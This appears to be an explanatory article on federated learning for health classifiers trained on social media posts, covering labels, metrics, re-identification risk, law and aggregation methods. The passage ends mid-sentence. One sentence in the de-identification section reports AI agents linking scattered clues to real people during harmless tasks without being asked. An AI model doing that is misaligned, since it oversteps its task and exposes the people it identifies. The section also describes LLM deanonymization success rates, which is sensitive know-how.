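# Training health models on social media data: federated learning, privacy protection and resistance to manipulation

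## Health information in social media posts and why it is hard to share

People post on social media about their health, such as a new diagnosis, a bad month, or a rash after starting a new prescription. For more than a decade, researchers have used these posts to train classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, hoping to detect illness earlier or track it across a population. Much of the interest comes from the limits of clinical care. Many people in distress never see a clinician, but a good number of them write posts. *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* (Shelat, Salvi and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 720,000 suicides a year and cites a meta-analysis of 365 studies in which long-term prediction of suicidal thoughts and behaviour was only slightly better than chance.

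The same posts are hard to share because a research group that collects them ends up with a database of vulnerable people, most of whom never agreed to be in it. One response is federated learning, in which many data holders train one shared model by sending a server changes to the model instead of their posts. *A Systematic Review of Federated and Cloud Computing Approaches* (Fiaz, Kanwal and Al-Said Ahmad, 2025) compared 17 studies of federated learning for mental health. Five dealt with depression, more than with any other condition. For social media text, the evidence is mostly about depression and suicide risk. Most of it comes from simulations, in which researchers divide an existing dataset among pretend participants.

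### What the classifiers look for

All the example posts here are invented.

In depression detection, a classifier estimates whether a writer is depressed. A post such as "Third week of calling in sick. I sleep all day and wake up tired" might suggest depression, but a single gloomy post is weak evidence, and researchers often classify a user from the whole posting history. *FedMental* (Abdelkadir, Ratnam and colleagues, 2026), which tests federated learning on posts from X and Reddit, does this with up to about 3,000 posts per person.

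Many datasets grade suicide risk on four or five levels. Grading accounts for posts like "I've stopped making plans for after the summer", which are worrying but not explicit, and helps a moderator with two hundred flagged posts decide which to read first.

Drug regulators and manufacturers are interested in social media posts about adverse reactions because patients often mention side effects online that they never report to a doctor. In a post such as "two weeks on the new blood pressure tablets and my ankles have swollen up", a classifier has to connect the swelling with the tablets.

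Health mention detection separates posts that report real illness from those that use illness as a figure of speech. For example, "Mum had a heart attack on Sunday" is a health mention, but "nearly had a heart attack when I saw the bill" is not. Anyone who counts posts to track a disease needs this step.

Eating disorder content is mostly a problem for platforms, which may want to remove a post, stop recommending it or offer help. A keyword filter misses posts like "Wore the big jumper to dinner again so nobody would ask."

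### Training a classifier and scoring it

A text classifier takes in text and gives out a probability for each category. What it gives out depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers: a simple model has about one per word in its vocabulary, a language model has many millions. Training starts from posts with known answers, called labels. A formula called the loss measures how far the classifier's answers are from the labels. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would grow if that weight went up a little. Training then moves every weight a small step the other way:

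new weight = old weight − step size × gradient entry

and repeats this thousands of times. The gradient depends on the words in the training posts, so it carries information about them. That matters a great deal once participants start sending model changes to one another.

Most researchers now start from a pretrained language model rather than random weights. The model has already been trained on large amounts of ordinary text, usually by predicting missing words, and researchers continue the training on their labelled posts. BERT, released by Google in 2018, is a common choice. MentalBERT is a version of BERT trained further on about 13 million sentences from Reddit forums about depression, anxiety and suicide.

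Scoring needs some care because ill people are usually the minority. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are depressed, and a classifier flags 120 people, 60 of them correctly. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 60 of 120, or 50%. Recall, the share of depressed users who are flagged, is 60 of 100, or 60%. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.55, and is low if either is low. The F1 score for the 900 other users is 0.94, and macro F1, the plain average over the two classes, is 0.74. Accuracy, the share of all users classified correctly, is 90%, but a classifier that never flags anyone would also reach 90% accuracy, with a macro F1 of 0.47.

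Even a good macro F1 can be misleading, because benchmark datasets tend to contain similar numbers of ill and healthy users. The depression data of Abdelkadir and colleagues contain 2,635 users labelled as depressed and 3,034 controls. If a classifier catches 85% of depressed users and wrongly flags 15% of the others, 85% of its flags are correct in an evenly split test, but only 23% are correct in a population where one person in twenty is depressed.

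### Where the labels come from

Ideally, a clinician who had examined the writer would provide the label. Such labels are expensive to collect, and privacy rules often prevent institutions from sharing them, so researchers use substitutes.

Without a confirmed diagnosis, researchers usually rely on the user's own statement. A program searches for phrases like "I was diagnosed with depression", a person may check that the statement looks genuine, and all of that user's posts then count as written by a depressed person. One of the most widely used datasets of this kind comes from a 2015 competition at CLPsych, a workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology. It includes 477 Twitter users with a stated diagnosis and 872 controls, drawn at random so that the two groups matched in apparent age and gender.

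In *Then and Now*, Harrigian and Dredze (2022) re-examined those accounts years later. For each period, an annotator read up to 30 tweets per person, chosen because they most raised a classifier's estimate of depression, and looked for the depression symptoms listed in the standard psychiatric manual. In the depression group, 76% showed at least some evidence of depression in 2012–2015, 45% in 2015–2018 and 39% in 2018–2021. Accounts keep their depression label even after people recover. About 4% of the controls also showed strong evidence of depression in the first period. These numbers are rough, since 30 tweets can miss a lot of evidence and two further raters agreed with the annotator only moderately (0.44 to 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

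Classifier performance hardly fell, although one would expect a bigger drop if half the labels had gone stale. Within the first period, a classifier ranked a random member of the depression group above a random control 71% of the time; within the later periods it did so 66% and 68% of the time. Harrigian and Dredze suspect that the classifiers partly detect the kind of person who announces a diagnosis in public, rather than depression itself. Pop-star fan accounts were overrepresented in the depression group, as were daily horoscopes among the controls. The researchers filtered those out, but the depression group was also more willing to discuss sex, drugs and family rows in public. A classifier that relies on this openness would do well on the benchmark but would be bad at identifying depressed people who keep such things private.

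Forum membership is an even easier label to collect. Under this approach, anyone who posts in r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit support forum, counts as at risk, but people also go there to comfort others. One of the datasets in *FedMental* covers 500 users of Reddit mental health forums, sorted into five groups based on the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a clinical instrument. Abdelkadir and colleagues treat the 210 users in the two lowest groups, "supportive" and "indicator", as controls. By that standard, membership alone would have wrongly labelled 42% of the 500 users as at risk. A person at risk who avoids such forums can also easily end up among the controls.

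Expert rating against a clinical scale comes closest to a medical judgement, although the expert still sees only text. Such ratings are scarce. The suicide-risk data that Shelat and colleagues used consist of 1,635 posts by 153 authors, labelled with four risk levels and 24 clinical factors such as hopelessness. One factor appears in only 8 posts. With so little data, chance strongly affects the results. Three training runs that differed only in random seed gave macro F1 scores of 0.60, 0.61 and 0.52 on the factors. Shelat and colleagues tested 31 standard techniques, and 26 brought no reliable gain. A difference of two or three points between methods on data like these may well be due to chance.

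### Why removing names is not enough

Before researchers share a dataset they usually strip out usernames, links and other obvious identifiers. The words remain, and anyone can search for words.

In *Don't quote me*, Ayers, Caputi and colleagues (2018) tested whether readers could trace tweets quoted in health research to the accounts that posted them. They collected 112 population-health papers from 2015 and 2016 that had mined Twitter. Of these, 81 quoted at least one tweet, and in 68 of the 81, searching for the quoted text led to the account of at least one quoted user. Only one paper reported consent to disclose identifying information. Researchers have continued to quote posts. In a 2024 review, *Reporting of Ethical Considerations in Qualitative Research Utilizing Social Media Data*, 76 of 108 health studies did so. Of those, 52 quoted only verbatim, and just 17 of the 52 described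 any steps to de-identify the users.

Researchers can paraphrase the posts they quote in a paper, but a training set is harder to paraphrase because the classifier needs the original wording. The makers of the CLPsych data had replaced the account names and erased the key. Harrigian and Dredze, who had permission and a list of the original accounts, still compared timestamps and text to produce an updated dataset with 444 of the 477 depression users. An outsider would not have that list, but might be able to use a large archive of public tweets instead.

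Until recently, people whose posts don't appear in search engines or whose accounts don't show their names had some protection, because identifying them took tedious work. Language models can now do this work cheaply. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of each user's posts to a language model with web search. The model correctly identified 226 users (67% recall), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

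These were easy targets, as the paper acknowledges. People who link their LinkedIn page aren't trying to be anonymous, and the summaries kept details such as employers. A second experiment more closely resembles someone opening a new account to talk about an illness. Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' comment histories into two parts, separated by a year, and had models match the earlier part to the later one among 10,000 candidates. At 99% precision, the models still matched about a third of the users. Matching works much better with more text. When the only clues were opinions about films, recall at 90% precision was 3% for users with one film in common between their two profiles and 48% for users with ten or more. A throwaway account with one post is therefore much safer than an account with a long history, but depression classifiers use long histories.

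Stronger redaction offers limited protection. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) built 822 synthetic interviews from public facts about real people and had fifteen model configurations try to identify them. They then masked named entities, such as people and organisations, in a sample of the transcripts that the models had identified, and at least one configuration still succeeded on 85.3%. Replacing true details with plausible false ones halved the average success rate, but false details would damage a health dataset. The interviews were about work, and their subjects had public web pages, so the percentage does not carry over to health posts. However, a combination of details such as a job, a town and an unusual hobby can also identify the writer of a health post, and a rare disease narrows the field further. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that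 AI agents sometimes linked scattered clues to a real person during a harmless task, without being asked to.

*Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026) studied private messages donated by young people. The researchers replaced identifying text automatically, never read the messages themselves and ran their language models inside a secure computing environment. The paper describes de-identification as a way to reduce risk and does not promise anonymity.

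Most datasets are shared under lighter rules that require ethics review and a signed data use agreement. Abdelkadir and colleagues point out that these rules put the burden on whoever holds the data and exclude researchers whose institutions have no review board. As a result, the field has few benchmark datasets, and many of them are small. No agreement solves the further problem that copies of a post remain after the user deletes it.

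### What the law covers

Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids processing health data, one of its "special categories", unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, scientific research under safeguards, or data that the person has "manifestly made public". The regulation defines health data as information that reveals something about a person's health, so a post can qualify without naming an illness. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests, that data fall under Article 9 when someone can deduce a sensitive fact from them. By that reasoning, a classifier's label of "probably depressed" on an identifiable account is very likely health data, even if none of the posts mention health. The exception for public data fits such a label poorly, because the user published only the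 posts.

The rules may change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. One amendment would have made the definition of personal data depend on whether the organisation holding the data could identify the person. The Council of European Dentists (2026) warned that a company could then declare itself unable to identify anyone and train AI on health data outside the strict rules. White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states rejected that change in the negotiating position they agreed in October 2026. They did accept the use of sensitive data in AI training, with safeguards. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, so the existing text still applies.

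The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), covers only data held by health insurers, most healthcare providers, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and the firms that work for them. It protects a sentence about panic attacks in a therapist's notes but not in a Reddit post. Data outside HIPAA may still fall under the Federal Trade Commission's powers against deceptive practices, its breach notification rule for health apps, or state laws such as Washington's My Health My Data Act. According to Paubox's *Senate committee advances privacy bill for non-HIPAA health data*, enforcement outside HIPAA generally depends on whether a company kept the promises in its own privacy policy.

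In July 2026, a Senate committee voted 22–0 to advance the Health Information Privacy Reform Act (Alston & Bird, 2026). The bill would direct the health department to write privacy rules for identifiable health information held by companies outside HIPAA. The Senate HELP Committee's official summary, *S. 3097, Health Information Privacy Reform Act*, gives health apps, wearable devices and other consumer health technology as examples, so it is unclear whether the rules would cover an ordinary social network. In November, the department issued a revised HIPAA privacy rule. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) lists a 15-day deadline for giving patients their records and free transfers to personal health apps. Neither measure brings social platforms under HIPAA, and the free transfers may move more records to companies outside it.

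### Who can see or change what

Training a model without collecting posts centrally changes who has access to which information, but someone always has access to some of it. Fiaz and colleagues cite earlier security research which found that most healthcare deployments of federated learning lack a threat model, an explicit account of who might attack, with what access and for what purpose. The table gives a basic threat model. A client is one data holder in the training, such as a phone, a clinic or a research group, and an update is the change that a client makes to the shared model and sends to the server. One organisation can fill two roles, so a platform that runs the training server has the access listed in both rows.

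| Party | Can see | Can alter | Might want |
|---|---|---|---|
| User who writes the posts | Own posts; the shared model, if the user's phone is a client | Own posts; own update, if the phone is a client | Support without exposure; to avoid a flag or keep a post online |
| Platform | Users' posts, account details and often deleted material | Which posts it shows, removes or releases to researchers | To find users at risk; advertising income; less legal liability |
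| Server operator | The shared model at every stage; each client's update, unless encryption hides it | The model it sends out, the choice of clients and the way it combines updates | An accurate model; if dishonest, the text behind an update |
| Other participants (clients) | The shared model whenever they take part; their own data | Their own posts, labels and updates | A model that suits their own users; facts about other people's data; sabotage |
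| Outsider with access to the finished model | The model's answers, or all its weights if someone publishes them | The text they submit to it | To learn whether a certain person's posts were in the training data; to get a post past the classifier |

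## How federated training on users' posts works

Most federated learning uses federated averaging, a method developed at Google. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) describes it with phones in mind, because they hold typed text and photos that would make good training data but that few owners would want to upload. Health researchers later adopted the method. *A systematic survey on the application of federated learning* (Grataloup and Kurpicz-Briki, 2024) reviewed 27 studies on detecting mental states and everyday activities, and federated averaging made up about 65% of the methods they used.

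### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds. The server starts with a shared model, whose weights may be random or pretrained, and each round goes like this:

1. The server picks some of the clients at random. The share of all clients that it picks is the client fraction.
2. It sends each of them the current model.
3. Each client trains the model on its own posts, usually in many small steps.
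4. Each client sends back its update, the new weights minus the old ones. (Sending the whole new model amounts to the same thing, because the server knows what it sent out.)
5. The server averages the results, and the average becomes the shared model for the next round.

Clients with more data count for more in the average. If m clients took part, the server calculates each weight as

w_new = (n₁/n) × w₁ + (n₂/n) × w₂ + … + (n_m/n) × w_m

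where w₁ is the value of the weight after training on the first client, n₁ is the number of posts that client trained on, and n is the number of posts on all m clients together.

Suppose the model has only one weight, attached to the word "tired". The higher the weight, the more strongly a post containing "tired" counts as a sign of depression. The weight starts the round at 0.50, and the step size is 0.1. On Ana's phone the gradient is −2.5, so the weight moves to 0.75. The phone recalculates the gradient at the new value, gets −1.5, and moves the weight to 0.90. Ben's phone ends at 0.60. Chloe is mostly tired after running, so her phone ends at 0.30.

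| User | Posts | Share of posts | Weight after training | Update | Share × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 0.1 | 0.90 | +0.40 | 0.09 |
| Ben | 300 | 0.3 | 0.60 | +0.10 | 0.18 |
| Chloe | 600 | 0.6 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.18 |

The last column adds up to 0.45, and the server sends that value out in the next round. Two of the three phones raised the weight, but the shared value fell because Chloe's phone lowered it and she wrote more than half of the posts. A plain average would have given 0.60. Weighting by posts makes sense if every post matters equally, but it is less clearly right for a health model, which should work as well for people who post rarely as for people who post often.

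Averaging separately trained models can work badly unless they start from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two models for recognising handwritten digits, each trained on 600 images. The average was bad when the two models started from different random weights, but when they started from the same weights, it did much better on the full training set than either model alone. Federated averaging gives all the clients the same starting weights in every round.

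Clients do many training steps in each round so that training takes fewer rounds. In the simplest version of federated training, each client calculates and sends only one gradient per round. McMahan and colleagues compared the two versions on 10 million public posts from a large social network, which they grouped by author to simulate more than 500,000 phones. The task was to predict the next word, and 200 clients, less than 0.04% of the total, took part in each round. The model needed 820 rounds to predict 10.5% of words correctly, from a vocabulary of 10,000, when each client sent one gradient, but only 35 rounds when each client made a full pass over its posts in small batches. More local training is not always better. Five passes did slightly worse than one on these posts, and in a test on Shakespeare's plays, very many passes could stop improving the model or make it worse.

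### Who the clients could be

The clients in federated training can be phones, clinics or platforms. These differ in number and in how reliably they take part, but for health models the biggest difference is where the labels come from.

If phones are the clients, there could be thousands or millions of them, and people's posts stay on their own devices. McMahan and colleagues thought federated learning best suited tasks where normal use of the phone produces the labels. For example, a keyboard app predicts a word, and the word the owner then types is the label. Normal use doesn't produce a label for depression. The owner would have to fill in a questionnaire, or an app would have to look for a self-stated diagnosis, which is an unreliable label. Such a label also describes the person rather than a single post, so every post on a phone would have the same one. This is an extreme case of non-IID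 data (data whose distribution differs from client to client).

Phones are unreliable too. McMahan and colleagues expected them to train only while charging and connected to unmetered wi-fi, to join a few rounds per day, and to upload at 1 MB per second or less. Some phones never respond. Availability can also depend on the owner. In the paper's example, speakers of American and British English probably plug in their phones at different times. This problem could be worse for a depression model, because phones that lie idle all night may overrepresent people who sleep well.

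Federated training doesn't need many phones at once. *Privacy-first health research with federated learning* (Sadilek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) repeated eight published health studies with simulated federated training, treating each patient as a separate client. In one of them, on Covid infection among 9,275 people, using 2% of the clients in each round was enough to reach 99% of the best attainable score, and the pattern was similar in the others. However, the simulation picked the 2% at random, so it provides little evidence about what happens when the same kind of person is always missing.

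Clinics and research groups can supply better labels, from clinicians or trained annotators, and their computers stay on. A project might have between two and a few dozen of them, so losing even one can remove a large part of the data. Getting them to join is slow. Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, list what the partners have to agree on beforehand, such as who is responsible under data protection law, who owns the model and what happens when a participant withdraws consent. The partners also need to agree on who pays, since one site's training jobs run up bills on another site's machines. Many institutions have to make exceptions to their security rules before outside code can run near patient records, and the paper warns that discussing these exceptions can take longer than anything else. It recommends starting with two sites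 and a public or synthetic dataset. A clinic doesn't normally have patients' social media posts, so to train on them it would need to ask patients to donate them.

A platform already has its users' posts and can train on them centrally, so making it a client does not protect users from the platform itself. This arrangement only makes sense if several platforms want to build a model together without giving each other their data. There would be a few clients, all with reliable servers and enormous amounts of text. Their labels would probably come from moderators' decisions, user reports or keyword matches, which indicate that a post broke a rule or worried somebody but are not diagnoses.

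The size of the clients may matter less than expected. Sadilek and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths in hospital from intensive care records, including doctors' and nurses' free-text notes. Trained on pooled records, it ranked a random patient who died above a random survivor 78.0% of the time. The figure was 77.7% both with every patient as a client and with the patients split into 20 groups. The exception was a tuberculosis study, in which the coefficient linking HIV to tuberculosis outside the lungs was 1.16 in the original analysis, 1.35 with patients as clients and only 0.15 with whole medical centres as clients. Sadilek and colleagues attribute this to an under-specified problem.

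These were medical records rather than posts. Grataloup and Kurpicz-Briki give figures for social media text from a depression study by Liu. Precision was 0.79 when each client trained alone and rose to 0.82 with federated averaging, but pooling all the data in one place gave 0.85.

### How much data each round sends

An update contains one number for every trained weight, and a number usually takes up 4 bytes. The standard version of BERT has 110 million weights, so a full update is

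110,000,000 × 4 bytes = 440 MB

At the start of each round, the server sends each client 440 MB, and each client later uploads the same amount. At 1 MB per second, the upload takes more than seven minutes. With 200 clients, the server receives 88 GB per round. A hospital's connection can handle its share, but this is a heavy load for a volunteer's phone.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes the update much smaller. The full model stays frozen, and clients train only a small set of added weights, the LoRA adapter. Most of BERT's weights are in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Ordinary training can change every number in a matrix independently. LoRA allows only changes that come from multiplying two thin matrices, A and B:

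W = W₀ + B × A

Here W₀ is the frozen matrix, with d rows and k columns. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. r, called the rank, is small, often around 8. With a rank of 1, B is a single column and A is a single row. The change to the number in row 3, column 5 of W₀ is then the third number in B times the fifth number in A, so every row of the change is a multiple of A. A higher rank allows more complicated changes. The number of trained weights falls from d × k to r × (d + k).

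Many of the matrices in BERT have 768 rows and 768 columns, which makes 589,824 weights each. An adapter of rank 8 for one of them has 8 × (768 + 768) = 12,288 weights. A common choice is to adapt two matrices in each of BERT's 12 layers, or 24 in total, which gives an update of

24 × 12,288 × 4 bytes ≈ 1.2 MB

plus a few kilobytes for the final layer that does the classifying. This is about 370 times smaller than the full update, and a phone could upload it in little more than a second. The client still has to download the frozen model once, because the adapter does nothing without it. Every training step also still passes the text through the whole model, so LoRA does less for memory and computing time than it does for traffic.

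Averaging adapters also introduces an error, which is small when the clients' adapters are similar and can grow as they become less similar. Suppose A and B are single numbers, and the change each client makes is their product. One client ends with B = 1 and A = 1, a change of 1, and another ends with B = 3 and A = 3, a change of 9. The average change is 5. If the server averages the A's and the B's separately, it gets 2 for each, which gives a change of 4.

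In *FedMentalCare*, Sarwar (2025) used LoRA and federated averaging to detect stress in Reddit posts, with up to three simulated clients on a single graphics processor. BERT reached an F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.82 under central training, but this gap may be due to chance because the dataset has only 3,553 labelled passages. Two smaller models intended for phones, MobileBERT and MiniLM, had F1 scores of 0.67 and 0.68 and an accuracy of about 51%. A program that marked every passage as stressful would score about the same on both measures if about half of the test passages express stress, so the two smaller models seem to have learned almost nothing.

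### Tests with real phones

Two studies went partly beyond simulation. One ran the training on real phones, but with posts written by people other than the phones' owners. The other used phones to collect their owners' own words, but the researchers then uploaded the text and apparently simulated the federated training.

Ahmed, Muntakim and colleagues (2024), in *On-device Federated Learning in Smartphones for Detecting Depression from Reddit Posts*, ran the training on four Samsung phones and a Samsung tablet. They divided an existing Reddit dataset among the five devices, about 1,860 posts each. They had first planned to collect text from the devices' users, but decided against it because training needs a lot of data and checking its validity takes a lot of work. Each post had one of three labels (not depressed, moderately depressed or severely depressed), and training took ten rounds.

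The researchers compared three kinds of neural network, all much smaller than BERT. A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a post word by word and keeps a running summary. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the long short-term memory network (LSTM) are RNNs with extra weights that control what stays in the summary. The federated accuracy in the table is for the easiest setting, in which every device had the same mix of labels and took part in every round. Each range spans the values for the five devices.

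| Network | Accuracy, central | Accuracy, federated | Received per round | Sent per round | Battery use per round | Time to classify a post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 55.1% | 60.2% | 5.5 MB | 4.1 MB | 11–52 mAh | 3–24 ms |
| GRU | 65.4% | 65.9% | 11.7 MB | 9.4 MB | 22–70 mAh | 6–65 ms |
| LSTM | 64.6% | 65.7% | 14.9 MB | 11.9 MB | 35–84 mAh | 7–73 ms |

The load on the devices looks bearable, since even the LSTM used only about 2% of the oldest phone's battery per round. Loading and preparing the data took up to two seconds on most of the devices and three to four seconds on the oldest. The devices received more data than they sent because those that finished early kept checking whether the server had a new model.

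Federated training matched central training on accuracy, but average recall over the three labels fell from 48% to 44% for the GRU and from 47% to 40% for the LSTM. Giving every post the same label would produce an average recall of 33%. On the same data, an earlier group of larger language models had about the same accuracy as the GRU (65.8%) but a recall of 59%, so the networks that ran easily on phones missed many more of the posts with rarer labels. The results are also fairly noisy. When one of the five devices was left out of each round, the change in accuracy ranged from a three-point loss to a four-point gain, and there is no good reason why losing a fifth of the data should help.

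The researchers ran into problems even with five devices under their control. The cloud service that passed the models back and forth occasionally failed to respond, and someone had to restart the affected device by hand. Letting each device build its own tokenizer, the program that turns words into numbers, led to lower accuracy and bigger differences between clients than using a shared one. In every round, the fast devices had to wait for the slowest.

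Asynchronous updating removes the waiting. The server changes the shared model as soon as any one client replies, while the other clients carry on with the version they have. Their updates are out of date when they arrive, so the server gives them less weight. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Intelligent depression detection with asynchronous federated optimization*, divided each update by the number of changes the server had made since the client fetched its model, so an update that arrives after four changes counts for a quarter. They tested this on posts from 900 users of Weibo, a Chinese microblogging platform, with the training users spread over ten simulated devices. The best accuracy was 86.7%, the same as with federated averaging, but reaching it took 100 changes to the shared model instead of 200. Accuracy fluctuated more during training. The simulation gave each device an equal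 share of the data, 72 users, whereas the data on real phones would be spread less evenly.

*FedTherapist* (Shin, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) is the study that collected people's own words. It recruited 52 people in the United States and Canada through Amazon's crowdwork site and kept 46 after removing those with suspicious data. For ten days, an app recorded what they typed in any application and transcribed what they said near the phone, after filtering out other people's voices. It gathered an average of about 4,500 typed and 13,500 spoken words per person, a much broader and much more private record than someone's public posts. At the end, participants filled in the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, and the researchers counted a score above 5 as at least mild depression.

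The researchers trained a model on 45 participants, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each participant. The model's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random depressed participant above a random non-depressed one, was 0.775 with typed and spoken text together, 0.710 with typed text alone, and 0.627 with spoken text alone. A centrally trained model that used sensor data such as sleep times, location and phone unlocks reached 0.625. Shin and colleagues also built a more elaborate version with separate models for text from different situations, such as at home or at night. Its AUROC for depression was lower, at 0.721, but it gave better estimates of daily stress, anxiety and mood, which the simpler version had estimated less well than the sensor-based model.

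The 0.775 may be too high, because Shin and colleagues chose the language model that produced it, DistilBERT, for doing best on these same 46 people. In the same test, standard BERT scored 0.560, and MobileBERT scored 0.319, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. With differences this large between similar models, much of the advantage over sensor data could come from choosing a model that scored highest by chance. Shin and colleagues call their evaluations exploratory.

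FedTherapist's measurements on two phones, a 2016 Google Pixel and a 2021 Samsung Galaxy S21, are more solid, and they show that training with LoRA still needs substantial memory and computing time. Training a BERT-type model with LoRA took about 850 MB of memory, and one pass over a typical participant's amount of text took 14 seconds on the Pixel and 39 on the Galaxy. The researchers also tried freezing the language model and training only a small classifier on the numbers it produces, which took about 220 MB and less than a tenth of a second per pass. Such a classifier can have fewer than a thousand weights, which makes its update about 3 KB. LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, needed more than 8 GB of free memory and would not load on either phone.

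In a preliminary comparison with 40 training participants, the frozen model needed the least computing power and was also the most accurate. It scored 0.716, compared with 0.524 for the BERT-type model with LoRA and 0.406 for LLaMA-7B. Shin and colleagues suspect that the larger models memorised their few training participants, and that more data would help. Federated learning could in principle supply that data, but only if many more people agreed to take part and answer questionnaires.

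### What is in use in 2026

Phone keyboards are the established everyday use of federated learning. Google has used it to train next-word prediction for its Gboard keyboard, and Ahmed and colleagues count Google's work on Android phones among the first implementations outside simulation. The task suits the method unusually well because typing continually produces labels without manual annotation, there are a great many phones, and a bad suggestion does little harm.

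In medicine, the clients are usually institutions. Ellrott and colleagues mention successful applications to chest X-rays, marking out structures in medical images and predicting how Covid patients will fare. The European Health Data Space, an EU scheme for exchanging health data across borders, is testing a federated model for both treatment and research, according to *The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning*.

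Work on health-related social media posts is far behind this. Grataloup and Kurpicz-Briki described federated learning for mental health and activity recognition as still in its "early stages" in 2024, and only three of the studies they reviewed used social media text. One of these was the simulation by Li and colleagues. FedTherapist and the phone app built by Ahmed and colleagues are both research prototypes, and neither study trained a shared model on people's phones using posts the owners had written. It would also be hard to tell whether such a model was working, because developers of a depression classifier would have to wait for users to fill in another questionnaire, whereas a keyboard gets feedback on its predictions within seconds.

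## What happens when users, languages and labels differ

Federated averaging works best when each client's posts resemble a small random sample of everyone's posts, but they rarely do. One person writes 40 posts a year and another 4,000, a clinic in Seoul has mostly Korean text, and a support group has more depressed members than a running club. These differences make the data non-IID, and Fiaz and colleagues point out that federated averaging has known limitations on such data.

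### How averaging goes wrong

Take a model with a single weight w, attached to the word "tired", and two users with equally many posts. Dana writes "tired" constantly, so the weight matters a lot for classifying her posts, and the best value for them is 1. Eli hardly uses the word, and the best value for his posts is 0. Their losses are

Dana: 4.5 × (w − 1)²

Eli: 0.5 × w²

The total loss is lowest at w = 0.9, where it equals 0.45. Dana's gradient there is −0.9 and Eli's is +0.9, so they cancel. If each phone sends one gradient per round, the shared weight settles at 0.9. But if each phone trains until its own loss stops falling, Dana's returns 1, Eli's returns 0, and the average is 0.5, with a total loss of 1.25. The average counts both phones equally, although the weight barely affects Eli's posts. Further rounds don't help, because both phones return the same values every time.

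Researchers call this client drift. *FedHST*, which proposes one of many remedies, attributes it to clients making several passes over their own data before the server averages the results. Those extra passes also let federated averaging work in few rounds, so reducing drift usually means more communication between the clients and the server.

The same thing happens in language models with millions of weights. *Breaking the Structural Identity* (2026) used cosine similarity to compare the LoRA updates of two clients with different mixes of labels, on four standard text datasets. Cosine similarity is 1 when two updates point the same way and 0 when their directions are unrelated. It was low across the model's layers, so no single direction suited both clients.

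In the most extreme case, each user's phone is a client and all its posts carry the owner's label. A model trained on the phone of a user labelled depressed can bring its loss close to zero by predicting "depressed" for any text, and one trained on a control user's phone can do the same by predicting "not depressed", because neither phone has posts from the other group for comparison. The shared model can still learn, because averaging roughly cancels these blanket predictions and leaves the effect of words that one group uses more than the other. This works best when every round includes plenty of users from both groups and the phones don't train for long on their own. If one user in twenty is depressed and the server picks ten phones at random for each round, about 60% of rounds include no depressed user (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

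### FedProx and FedOpt

FedProx tackles drift on the client. Each client minimises its usual loss plus a penalty for moving away from the model it received:

loss on own posts + (μ/2) × ‖w − w_start‖²

Here w_start is the shared model at the start of the round, ‖w − w_start‖² is the sum of the squared changes over all weights, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. With μ = 9, Dana's and Eli's shared weight settles at 0.83 instead of 0.5, but training is slower because each round closes only 30% of the remaining distance. With μ = 0.01, the weight settles at 0.502, so the penalty has almost no effect. The right value depends on the scale of the loss and the amount of local training, so it has to be found by trial.

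FedOpt changes what the server does with the updates. In plain averaging, the server adds the average update, Δ, to the shared model. In FedOpt, it treats Δ like a gradient and feeds it to an optimizer, a rule for turning gradients into steps. With Adam, a popular optimizer, the server calculates for each weight

m = β₁ × previous m + (1 − β₁) × Δ

v = β₂ × previous v + (1 − β₂) × Δ²

new weight = old weight + step size × m / (√v + τ)

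The first line keeps a running average of recent updates, which reduces the random variation caused by which clients took part. The second keeps a running average of their squares. Dividing by √v gives relatively larger steps to weights whose updates are usually small, such as those for a word that only a few users write. β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages change, and τ is a small number that prevents division by zero. FedAvgM is a simpler method that uses momentum, which carries over part of the earlier updates, but does not rescale the update for each weight.

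FedOpt does not remove drift. When the weight Dana and Eli share is 0.5, her phone sends +0.5 and his sends −0.5. These updates average to zero, so the server cannot detect the problem.

### One user per client

Abdelkadir and colleagues simulated the extreme case in *FedMental*, with each user as a client. For depression they combined three datasets from X: the CLPsych data, a set with one month of posts from each of 3,680 users, and a set of 531 users from seven English-speaking countries. This gave them 3,967 users for training and 1,136 for testing. For suicide risk they combined two Reddit datasets, with 1,131 users for training and 324 for testing. (The paper's descriptions of those two datasets add up to fewer users than its splits contain, without an explanation.)

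They trained seven models: logistic regression, which has about one weight per word, and six language models from the BERT family. Each model was trained in 12 federated settings, which combined three aggregation rules (federated averaging, FedProx with μ = 0.01, and FedOpt) with four client fractions (10%, 30%, 50% and 70%). Training lasted up to 100 rounds, with up to 50 passes over a client's posts in each round. Nearly half of the training users were depressed, so the rounds were more balanced between depressed and non-depressed users than they would be in a real population.

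The best centralized model for depression reached a macro F1 of 85.63 and the best federated one 83.16. For suicide risk the figures were 85.44 and 84.09. Abdelkadir and colleagues conclude that federated training performs comparably to centralized training. The full depression results look less favourable:

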